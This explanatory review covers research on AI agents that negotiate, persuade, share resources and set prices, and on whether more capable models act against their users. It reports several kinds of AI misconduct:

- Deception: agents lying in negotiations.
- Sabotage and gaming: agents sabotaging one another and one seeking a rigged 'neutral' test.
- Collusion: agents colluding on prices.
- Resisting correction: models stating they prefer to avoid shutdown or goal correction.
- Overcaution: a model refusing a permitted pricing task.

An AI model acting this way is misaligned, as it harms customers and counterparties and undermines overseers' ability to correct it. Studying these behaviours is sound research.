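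Zhu and colleagues added two steps to the agents' reasoning in each round of negotiation, tracking what the other side seemed to want and planning the next move. With these steps, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 negotiating a job offer captured 90 per cent of the largest possible joint surplus, up from 80 per cent. Two copies of GPT-5 improved only from 96 to 97 per cent. Pairs of business students captured 87 per cent.

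### Who gains from a supply contract

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, show in more detail how a larger gain is divided. In their 9,840 negotiations, one agent acted for a shop and the other for its supplier. They had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity q and a total payment T, and if they failed, both got nothing. Each unit cost the supplier $30 to make and sold in the shop for $60. If D is the number of units that customers want, then

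shop's expected profit = 60 × E[min(D, q)] − T,

supplier's profit = T − 30q,

where E[min(D, q)] is the number of units the shop can expect to sell. T disappears when the two profits are added, so the quantity determines the joint surplus and the payment only divides it. For example, suppose the shop orders 40 units and expects to sell 36. The joint surplus is 60 × 36 − 30 × 40 = $960. A payment of $1,600 gives the shop $560 and the supplier $400, while a payment of $1,800 gives them $360 and $600.

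Liang and Xu had AI agents bargain on behalf of a supplier and a shop. Only the shop's agent knew whether demand would be high or low, so the supplier's agent had to judge whether a request for a small order was honest. The researchers tested a flagship, a mid-tier and a baseline model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, at first pairing each model with itself. In these pairings, the flagship models captured 98.9 per cent of the largest possible joint surplus, the mid-tier models 96.4 per cent and the baseline models 91.0 per cent.

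The weakest models also agreed to more loss-making contracts, even though the prompt told agents to reject them. These contracts resulted from 19.2 per cent of negotiations between baseline models, compared with 0.6 per cent for mid-tier models and none for flagships. For GPT-4o-mini, the figure was 36.2 per cent. The two models with the most loss-making contracts were the only non-reasoning models, and all three baseline models came from an older generation, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size or training compute.

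The table compares each developer's baseline and flagship models. All figures are percentages of the largest possible joint surplus. The last two columns are approximate because they combine each model's average efficiency with its average split, and Liang and Xu left loss-making deals out of the split.

| Model on both sides | Joint surplus | Shop's part | Supplier's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.6 | 34 | 51 |
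| GPT-5.2 | 98.2 | 37 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.7 | 44 | 55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.8 | 54 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.8 | 47 | 42 |
| Qwen3-Max | 98.7 | 90 | 8 |

Both sides gained from the better OpenAI model, though the supplier gained more. With Alibaba's Qwen models, the combined total rose by 9 points, but the supplier's share fell by four fifths. Both sides were using the same model, so a gap in capability can't explain the supplier's loss. The Qwen flagship seems to bargain much better for shops than for suppliers. Liang and Xu suspect that differences in training are the cause, but they did not test this.

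They also paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini. The table gives the shop's share of the joint surplus, in per cent.

| Shop's agent | Supplier uses GPT-5-mini | Supplier uses GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 41.9 | 35.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.3 | 37.9 |

Each side got a larger share with the stronger model, whichever model the other side used. By a rough calculation from the published averages, upgrading only the supplier's agent raised the joint surplus from about 94 to 97 per cent of the maximum but cut the shop's part from about 39 to 34. This is the same pattern as in the invented example, on a smaller scale. If the shop then upgraded too, its part would recover to about 37, still below the original 39.

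GPT-5.2 got its larger share partly by holding out. As the supplier's agent, it took 2.46 rounds on average to reach a deal with GPT-5-mini, compared with 2.03 rounds when the roles were reversed. It earned $931 per deal in that role, and GPT-5-mini earned $680.

The stronger model does not always win when the models come from different developers. Acting for the supplier against the other two flagships, Qwen3-Max kept only 27 per cent of the joint surplus. Gemini 3 Pro took 67 per cent when acting for the shop and 48 per cent when acting for the supplier. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that some frontier models consistently dominated and exploited weaker ones in bargaining games, but that even frontier models still had systematic biases.

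Patience affected the split more than capability did. The prompt gave both agents each side's discount factor. In the negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the shop got about 67 per cent when each extra round cost it 10 per cent of its profit and cost the supplier 60 per cent. It got about 26 per cent when the supplier was more patient. Liang and Xu point out that a business can set its agent's patience in the prompt for free. But their agents were told the other side's patience as a fact, and a real supplier has no reason to believe a shop that says it is in no hurry.

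The flagships' efficiency advantage also disappears when payoffs are discounted for delay. They took 3.25 rounds on average to agree, while baseline models took 2.75, and after discounting both captured about 65 per cent of the possible joint surplus. More reasoning effort helped GPT-5.2 reach agreement sooner but did not significantly change the undiscounted total or the split, so its benefit depended on delay reducing the value of a deal.

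### Agents trading for their owners

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and traded with the others without consulting the employee again. In the market whose deals the employees later carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

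Anthropic ran four versions of this market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The employees learned of this difference only after completing a survey.

In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku (p = 0.001). Opus users may have taken some of these deals from Haiku users, since each item could be sold only once per market. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did (p = 0.030) and bought it for $2.45 less (p = 0.015). These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent acting for the same seller got $38 from the same buyer.

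A price difference only moves money from one owner to another. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap overstates the cost of having the weaker agent. It's more than twice the estimated gap of $2.45 for the same item, so much of it probably reflects differences in what was sold.

People represented by Haiku did not seem to notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split could easily arise by chance (p = 0.345), but 28 people are too few to rule out a moderate preference for Opus. People might look more closely at their results when the stakes are higher, such as when selling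 a house instead of a used bike.

Telling an agent to bargain hard did not significantly change its chance of selling or, after accounting for the owner's asking price, what it earned. Buying agents told to bargain hard paid no less. Tougher instructions therefore couldn't make up for a weaker agent, at least in a friendly market among colleagues. Both models came from one developer, so the results fit Liang and Xu's finding that the stronger model wins within a family and don't conflict with their mixed results across families.

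### People negotiating against an agent

Zhu and colleagues had business students negotiate with GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. In 89 sessions, the student tried to sell a property to the agent, with price as the only issue. In another 55, students negotiated a job offer with several issues, just after a lesson on trading concessions. More than 92 per cent of sessions in each exercise ended in a deal. Zhu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 matched or outperformed the trained students.

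Most people have never taken such a course, so they would probably do worse. In the property exercise, anything extra that GPT-5 gained came from the student. The job exercise gave both sides more opportunity to gain, and in a similar exercise, pairs of students had left about an eighth of the possible joint surplus unclaimed. In that kind of negotiation, an agent that is good at finding trades could make a person better off even if it took the larger share.

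An agent can also take more by lying, for example about its other offers. *PieArena* reports lie rates of about 40 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, 34 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 32 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with single figures or the low teens for xAI's models. This suggests that a strong negotiator doesn't have to lie as often as the first three models do, though the rates depend on another judge's reading of the transcripts.

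### Changing what people want

Bargaining depends on what each side wants, which a persuasive agent may be able to change. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI and the University of Oxford, compared AI with several groups of human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The table shows, in points on that scale, how far each human group moved opinion relative to a chat about something else, and how much further the AI moved it.

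| Human persuaders | Human effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had strong incentives, including a top prize of £1,000. They had chosen the policies and spent about eight paid hours researching them. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness did not improve significantly.

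The AI's lead seems to have come from how much it could write. It produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Compute helps make fast, long replies possible. But the experiment compared AI with people, so it doesn't show that a model trained with more compute would be more persuasive than a smaller one writing at the same speed.

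In another experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. Donors may be happy with the result, and someone who changes their mind after learning accurate facts may be better off. In a negotiation, however, the agent has a stake in what the other person believes. The AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue beforehand (7.0 points, versus 5.4 among those who knew more), so an agent may have the most influence over the people least prepared to question it.

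### When people take advantage of the machine

People also exploit machines that cooperate with them. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai et al., 2025) compared 600 participants in Japan with 604 from an earlier experiment in the United States. Each participant played one game for money with either another person or an AI agent.

In one of the games, the first player could stop, which gave both players 30 points each, or trust the second player. The second player then chose between 70 points each, or 100 for themselves and none for the first player. Taking the 100 points reduced the combined total from 140 to 100. The other game was a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows how often people cooperated, in per cent.

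| Country and game | With a person | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States, after the first player trusted them | 75 | 34 |
| Japan, after the first player trusted them | 66 | 56 |
| United States, prisoner's dilemma | 49 | 36 |
| Japan, prisoner's dilemma | 41 | 42 |

The differences between human and AI partners were statistically significant in the United States but not in Japan. Fear of being exploited can't explain the American results in the first game, because the second player already knew that the AI had trusted them. That leaves greed, which Leibo and colleagues define as the temptation to defect against a cooperator.

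Americans also felt less guilty about exploiting an AI than about exploiting a person, with average ratings of 0.7 and 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 6. Japanese participants who exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, and felt similarly guilty about exploiting people. Guilt may make people less likely to exploit others, but the study shows only a correlation.

The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a difference of the size it observed in Japan, so people there may still sometimes treat machines worse than they treat humans. There is stronger evidence, at least in the trust game (p = 0.006), that the gap between how people treated human and AI partners was smaller in Japan than in the United States. The Japanese data also date from 2021, before most people had used a chatbot.

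These games used a very simple AI that cooperated at random, as often as human players had, and could not respond to what the person did. A more capable agent in a repeated game would be harder to exploit. The newer models that de Melo and colleagues tested, for example, cooperated with an extortionate partner less than a fifth of the time.

The AI's points also went to nobody, so exploiting it took nothing from any person. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people shared more with a computer when its earnings determined another person's pay. A shopping or negotiating agent always acts for someone, and people might treat it better if it reminded them whose money they were taking.

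## Many agents sharing resources or colluding

A developer with more chips can run more agents at once, and those agents will often need the same thing at the same time, such as a charging point, server time or a customer. If they fail to coordinate, they can crowd a resource until few of them get any use from it. If they coordinate well, they may harm people outside the group, for example when two shops' agents keep prices high for customers. Greater capability might therefore reduce crowding and increase collusion.

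### Seven small models and a limited resource

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studied crowding with seven agents that repeatedly chose whether to use a shared resource, as electric cars might with a few charging points. The resource could serve C agents at a time, and Johnson varied C from 1 to 6. If A agents try to use the resource in a round, each agent's payoff is as follows.

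| Agent's choice | Enough room (A ≤ C) | Overload (A > C) |
|---|---|---|
| Try to use it | +1 | −1 |
| Hold back | −1 | +1 |

An agent in this game never gains by joining an overload. Overloads therefore happen because agents misjudge what the others will do, unlike the attacks over scarce apples in Gathering, which benefited the attacker.

The agents ran on six small language models with 124 to 410 million parameters, one of which served two agents. The models did not reason about the game. Each read a string of digits showing how many agents had tried in recent rounds, and predicted the next digit. Separate code added up the probabilities that the model gave to the digits from 0 to C. This produced a forecast f, the chance that there would be room. The agent then tried to use the resource with probability

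df + (1 − d)(1 − f),

where d, between 0 and 1, is how closely the agent follows its forecast. If f is 0.8, an agent with d = 1 tries 80 per cent of the time. An agent with d = 0 does the opposite of what its forecast suggests and tries 20 per cent of the time.

Johnson compared five levels of what the paper calls sophistication.

| Level | Models | Agents learn | Agents form groups | Source of results |
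|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | No | No | Calculation |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No | Calculation |
| 3 | Different | No | No | Simulation |
| 4 | Different | Yes | No | Simulation |
| 5 | Different | Yes | Yes | Simulation |

Learning lets each agent change its own d over time. Grouping adds code that sorts agents with similar d into "tribes" and lets an agent switch when its tribe does badly.

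When the resource could serve fewer than about half of the agents, level 1 had the fewest overloads and level 2 the most. When it could serve more than about 60 per cent of them, levels 4 and 5 had almost none. The results for all five levels crossed near the point where the resource could serve half of the agents. Grouping helped only when the resource was scarce. With 15 agents, grouping lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when the resource could serve 40 per cent of them and raised it by 8.9 points when it could serve 67 per cent.

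Much of this crossover follows from how the agents split up. At level 5 they usually formed two opposing groups of three, with one agent left over. When the resource is scarce, the forecast predicts no room, so the agents that follow it hold back and the contrarians try. When the resource is plentiful, the two groups swap roles. Three or four agents try in both cases, which is too many for two charging points but not for five. The agents therefore cause almost no overloads at high capacity, but this makes them look better coordinated than they are, because some charging points stand empty while cars that could use them wait.

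Johnson also reports that some agents do very well when the group does badly. With room for only one agent, the forecast-followers at level 5 won 84.2 per cent of rounds, although the resource was overloaded in 91.5 per cent of all rounds. An agent can win by using the resource only when the resource isn't overloaded, which was the case in 8.5 per cent of rounds. At least about nine tenths of the wins therefore came from holding back, which leaves a car's battery empty.

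The comparison with level 1 is also uneven. Level 1 is a calculation rather than a simulation with language models. It assumes that each agent independently tries to use the resource with probability C/7, which requires knowing the capacity, C, and the number of agents, 7. The agents in the simulations knew neither. By the binomial formula, agents following this rule would overload the resource in 26 to 36 per cent of rounds, depending on the capacity.

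The levels also do not measure compute, since seven different small models need about as much computation as seven copies of one model of similar size, and learning only adjusts one number per agent. The study shows that adding features to a group of agents can make crowding worse, but it does not test whether larger models crowd more.

### Why similar choices cause overloads

Suppose N agents each try to use a resource with probability q. Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' choices, which is 0 if they choose independently and 1 if they always choose alike. Average demand is Nq in both cases. But as Mori and Johnson (2026) show in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, the variance of demand is

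Nq(1 − q)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

Suppose ten cars share seven charging points, and each car tries to charge in half of the rounds. If the cars choose independently, the number trying to charge has a variance of 2.5 and exceeds seven in about 5 per cent of rounds. If all ten run the same software on the same information and always choose alike, the variance is 25, and all ten try to charge in half of the rounds.

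Correlation always makes demand swing more widely, but it doesn't always make overloads more frequent. With only two charging points, independent cars would overload them in about 95 per cent of rounds. Identical cars would overload them in 50 per cent and leave both points empty in the rest.

Copies of the same model often make similar choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started work on a computer game at the same moment. Eighteen of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested a turn 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

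Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in these experiments, since they will have different histories and developers. But a company that uses extra compute to run a thousand copies of one agent on similar tasks would recreate the experimental conditions.

### The same game with larger models

Johnson cites an experiment by Mori and Johnson from a month earlier as evidence that the crowding is not due to the use of small models. The experiment compared GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the smaller or older GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. The payoffs were the same as in the table above, but these agents' prompt included the number of players and the number the resource could serve. It also instructed each agent to maximise its own payoff.

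When four agents shared a resource with room for two, the large models overloaded it in 72.5 per cent of rounds and the small ones in 53.8 per cent. Agents that decided by coin flip would have overloaded it in 31.25 per cent. On its face, the gap between large and small models is the clearest evidence that more capable models overload a shared resource more often.

This evidence is weak, as Mori and Johnson largely accept. The runs with large and small models may also have differed in the personalities the prompts gave the agents and in how much randomness the researchers added to the agents' choices. Personality had a much larger effect than size. When three agents shared a resource with room for one, the same large models overloaded it in 25 per cent of rounds if every prompt described a cautious character, and in 89 per cent if every prompt described an optimist.

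Another result in the paper is hard to reconcile with the 72.5 per cent figure. When there is room for only two of the four agents, every overload involves at least three, so an overload rate of 72.5 per cent means that the average agent joined an overload in at least 54 per cent of rounds. But Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent runs with large models in a category whose members joined overloads in only 21 per cent of rounds on average.

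Overloads are also an imperfect sign of failure in this game. With three agents and room for one, if each tries with probability q, the expected number of winners is 3q(1 − q), which is largest when q is one half. The resource is then overloaded in half of all rounds. If each agent tried a third of the time, which matches average demand to capacity, overloads would fall to about 26 per cent of rounds, but fewer agents would win. A group that pursued its stated goal well would therefore do worse on overloads, the measure that matters to someone running a power grid.

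### Keeping a shared lake alive

An older experiment suggests the opposite. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulation called GovSim, in which five agents, all running the same model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining stock doubles, up to the 100-ton limit, but if less than 5 tons is left, it collapses for good. When the lake is full, the agents can take 50 tons a month in total, or 10 each, without shrinking the stock.

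The researchers also ran two versions with the same arithmetic, one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories polluting a river. The table combines all three versions and covers 11 of the 15 models. Each run lasted at most 12 months.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months (%) | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen-72B | 0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen-110B | 20 | 4.5 |
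| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0 | 1.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47 | 6.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 9.3 |

The best models were among the most capable of their time, but greater size did not guarantee better results. Llama-3-70B lasted no longer than Llama-3-8B, despite having almost nine times as many parameters.

Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor reasoning about consequences. They tested the models separately on the rules and arithmetic of the simulation, and scores on each test correlated closely with how long the resource survived. The correlation was strongest (R² = 0.92) for a test in which each model had to choose a sustainable amount on its own. No model did so more than about 30 per cent of the time, so the successful groups relied heavily on discussion. When the researchers stopped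 the four best models from talking, overuse rose by 22 per cent.

The average survival time rose by four months when agents got a short reminder that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Piatti and colleagues present this as a form of moral reasoning, in which one asks what would happen if everybody did the same. But the reminder also gave the agents the sustainable limit, so it may have helped simply because they no longer had to calculate it.

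Cooperation among the agents was fragile. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53 to 33 per cent. The catch was also shared less equally.

Reasoning alike helps agents share the lake but hurts them at the charging points. Every fisherman should catch the same 10 tons, so agents that think alike can all settle on that number. With seven cars and two charging points, two cars should go and five should stay away, and identical agents have no obvious way to decide which two go. The fishermen could also talk to each other, unlike the agents in the crowding games. These differences explain the conflicting results at least as well as any general effect of capability does.

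### Adding agents to one project

Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based computer game over 12 hours. In larger groups, a smaller fraction of the agents' proposed changes made it into the finished code. This fraction fell steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which opened 876 and 980 proposals in the 80-agent groups and closed few of them.

Newer models did better in large groups, though not always by working together. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes accepted. All the groups produced bad games, so a high acceptance rate did not mean the agents had cooperated on anything worthwhile.

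Dividing a task among agents can also lose information. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, with the facts needed to choose correctly split among the members. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of other models 17 to 36 per cent. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

Agents with incompatible instructions behaved much worse. Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. With every model, the agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce.

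The newer model was better at both making peace and fighting. The Mythos models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to decide which language to keep, and in one of them an agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The losing agents accepted the result and gave up on what their users had asked for, so a truce among agents can leave some users without the work they wanted. In many of the peaceful runs, however, agents asked a human to step in.

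### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

Fishermen who catch less preserve the lake's fish stock, but if they sell their fish, a smaller catch also raises the price. The same restraint that preserves a shared resource can therefore be collusion in a market.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple programs can learn this restraint without being told to collude. Their programs used Q-learning, the method behind the agents in Gathering. A program that receives both firms' latest prices can learn that cutting its price raises profit now but lowers it later, because the rival cuts its price in response. The programs ended up charging more than the competitive price. They punished a price cut for several periods, less severely each time.

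Many people doubted that this would happen in real markets because the programs needed long and costly training and competitors could easily exploit them, according to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). A language model is already trained and can handle many situations, so Fish and colleagues put GPT-4 in the same kind of market.

Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the first firm sells

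100x₁/(x₁ + x₂ + 1) units, where xᵢ = e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25).

The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither firm. If both firms charge 1.47 in a single round, each earns 22.29 and neither can earn more by changing its price alone. Their combined earnings would be highest if both charged 1.92, when each would earn 33.75. Customers would then pay 31 per cent more per unit and, by the formula, buy about 73 units in total instead of 94.

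The market is a prisoner's dilemma. If one firm charges 1.92, the other can cut its price to about 1.66 and earn about 41, while the first firm's profit drops to about 20. Putting these numbers into the threshold for grim trigger gives

(41 − 33.75)/(41 − 22.29) ≈ 0.39.

Two firms that believe the market has at least a 0.39 probability of continuing can therefore keep the price at 1.92 by threatening to return to competition permanently.

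### Language models that set prices

In Fish and colleagues' main experiment, each firm's agent set a price in each of 300 periods. It could see up to 100 past periods of prices, along with its own sales, profits and notes. The prompt asked for the highest long-run profit and did not suggest colluding. The agents could not communicate and were not aware that the competitor was a computer.

In one version of the prompt, the researchers repeated that profit was the goal. In the other, they pointed out that charging less than the competitor usually leads to more sales. They ran each version 21 times, and both led to prices above the competitive level. The price averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods with the reminder about undercutting. Prices were substantially higher with the first version, sometimes above 1.92, and profits came close to the most the firms could earn together.

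Fish and colleagues tested whether the agents kept prices high to avoid a price war or simply because they had failed to find a better strategy. They returned to early periods of finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had originally. Agents also followed a competitor's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several periods, much as Q-learning programs do. These results are good evidence that the threat of retaliation helped keep prices high, whether or not that counts as collusion.

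Telling the agents to prefer earlier profits made no clear difference. The average price was still 1.69, although impatient firms should find it harder to sustain high prices. The prompt did not specify how strongly to prefer earlier profits, so an agent could have followed the instruction and still valued future profits enough to keep prices high.

Agents can also collude as buyers. In repeated auctions for an item that both bidders valued equally, competition should have pushed bids up to the item's full value. Bidders who were told in their prompt that lower bids mean lower payments made an average profit of 11.5 per cent of that value, at the seller's expense, compared with 0.6 per cent for those told that higher bids win more often.

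Firms can avoid competing with each other by taking different parts of the market instead of matching prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents did this in a Cournot game with several products.

More recent models collude in larger groups too. Anthropic put three to eight Claude agents in a pricing game, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One agent argued in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Without a direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

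### Whether collusion rises with compute

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, using the prompt that had produced GPT-4's highest prices, which allows a rough comparison across model generations. GPT-5.2's price averaged 1.79. Its profit averaged 27.19, a little under halfway from the competitive level to the joint maximum, while GPT-4's profits had been close to that maximum. GPT-5.2 still kept prices high, but it gained less from doing so, even with long reasoning. The rerun also gave the agents a newer kind of memory, so the difference may not come from the model.

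Collusion does seem to require a minimum of capability. Before the main experiment, Fish and colleagues tested five models as the only seller in a market. GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all three of its runs, and GPT-3.5, Claude Instant, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 never did. An agent that can't find that price alone is unlikely to get a rival to keep to it. Claude 2.1 failed partly because it refused to continue in two of its three runs. In one refusal, it wrote that its advice could help manipulate prices.

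Fish and colleagues cite research by Han, Huffman and Liu (2024), who found that human managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while others undercut their competitors more and earned less. Better reasoning could have the same effect on AI agents, but the results for GPT-5.2 show no sign of it. A sentence in the prompt also changed GPT-4's prices considerably, and none of these experiments measured compute.

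Running more agents should, in theory, make collusion harder. Suppose n firms sell identical products and split the highest possible joint profit, Π, equally. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes almost all of Π once, and earns nothing after prices collapse. The threshold is then

(Π − Π/n)/(Π − 0) = 1 − 1/n,

which is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.88 for eight. Anthropic's eight-agent games show that a larger group doesn't rule collusion out, though they don't show how much harder it became.

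Compute could make collusion easier by letting firms change prices more often. A competitor that undercuts a shop can profit for weeks if the shop reviews its prices once a month, but if an agent reviews them every minute, the competitor gains almost nothing before the shop responds. Each firm then has much less reason to cut its price.

Many competing firms may also end up with copies of the same agent. Fish and colleagues found that two GPT-4 agents charged high prices even when their prompts differed, but the agent whose prompt mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more than its rival. Prices were higher still when both agents had the other prompt. They quote a law firm that already warns companies against adopting pricing software on the understanding that competitors use it too.

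## Whether more capable models act against their users

The agents in the pricing games cost customers money, but they were following their prompts. A model works against its own user when, for example, it hides a mistake or gets around a limit the user set. If larger models did this more often, extra compute would make them worse partners regardless of the game's payoffs.

Researchers look for tendencies to act against users by asking models which outcomes they prefer, by staging tasks in which a model could gain by misbehaving, and by combining many tests into an audit before a model's release. Questions are easy to ask, but a model's answers may not predict what it does. Staged tasks show behaviour, though the model may recognise them as tests. Audits are the broadest method, but the company that sells the model usually runs them.

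### Stated preferences

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) used language models to write 154 sets of test questions and gave them to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Larger models more often chose answers that expressed a wish to gain resources or to keep their goals unchanged. They also agreed more often with the user's opinion (sycophancy). Further training on human preferences strengthened the stated wish to avoid being shut down.

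Those models are now very old, and their sycophancy makes the answers hard to interpret. A model that gives the answers people seem to expect may also do so when they ask whether an AI wants power. Larger models can also do worse without having a bad motive. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which this happens. Eleven of the 99 entries won prizes, and many of the tasks were simple for people.

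Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether a model's preferences fit together. They used 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly gave 23 models two of these events and asked which they would prefer, swapping the order to reduce its effect. They then gave each event x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen to make this formula match the models' choices as closely as possible:

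P(x preferred to y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility 1 higher than y, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

The formula fitted more capable models better, with capability measured by MMLU, a test of general knowledge. More capable models were also less likely to contradict themselves by preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

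A model can have consistent preferences that don't conflict with anyone's interests, so the content of those preferences matters. Mazeika and colleagues scored each event by how much power it would give an AI. More capable models tended to dislike events in which an AI gained power by coercion, though some still favoured them. Models moderately liked other kinds of power, and this did not change with capability. These results are more reassuring than the earlier trend, although the newer models were also trained differently.

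A less reassuring result concerns corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people change its goals. The researchers described futures in which a model's preferences had been reversed, and more capable models objected more strongly to reversals of their firmest preferences. Some objections are reasonable, since a model that prefers honesty to lying ought to dislike a future in which it prefers lying. The result is worrying mainly because a developer may need to correct a preference that the model mistakenly considers good.

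Mazeika and colleagues also estimated how models trade one good against another. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, and that the model's own wellbeing had a higher utility than that of a middle-class American. These ratios are sensitive to small errors. The researchers fitted the utility of N lives as a × ln N + b. If two countries have the same a, one life in the country with the higher b equals e^(d/a) lives in the other, where d is the difference in b. The ratio reaches ten to one when d is only 2.3 times as large as a.

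All of this evidence comes from models choosing between descriptions of events, usually with only "A" or "B" allowed as an answer. No model had to bring an event about. Mazeika and colleagues note that their corrigibility results don't show present models actively resisting changes to their values.

### Consistent errors and random ones

Suppose a purchasing agent keeps overspending. If it always favours the same seller, it may be pursuing a goal that its user did not give it. If it orders a different wrong item from a different shop each time, no single goal explains its behaviour. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which kind of error becomes more common as models grow. They split a model's error on a task into two parts,

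error = bias² + variance,

and defined incoherence as variance divided by error. Bias measures how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance measures how much its behaviour changes from run to run.

If a correct action scores 0 and a forbidden one scores 1, an agent that takes the forbidden action every time has a bias² of 1, a variance of 0 and an incoherence of 0. An agent that takes it in one run out of ten has an average score of 0.1, so its bias² is 0.01, its variance is 0.09 and its incoherence is 0.9.

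Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, generally collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and Perez and colleagues' questions about AI risk. Errors were more incoherent on tasks where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Such tasks also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were more incoherent but about as accurate.

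Model size had a mixed effect. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger of these networks reduced bias faster than variance, meaning they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

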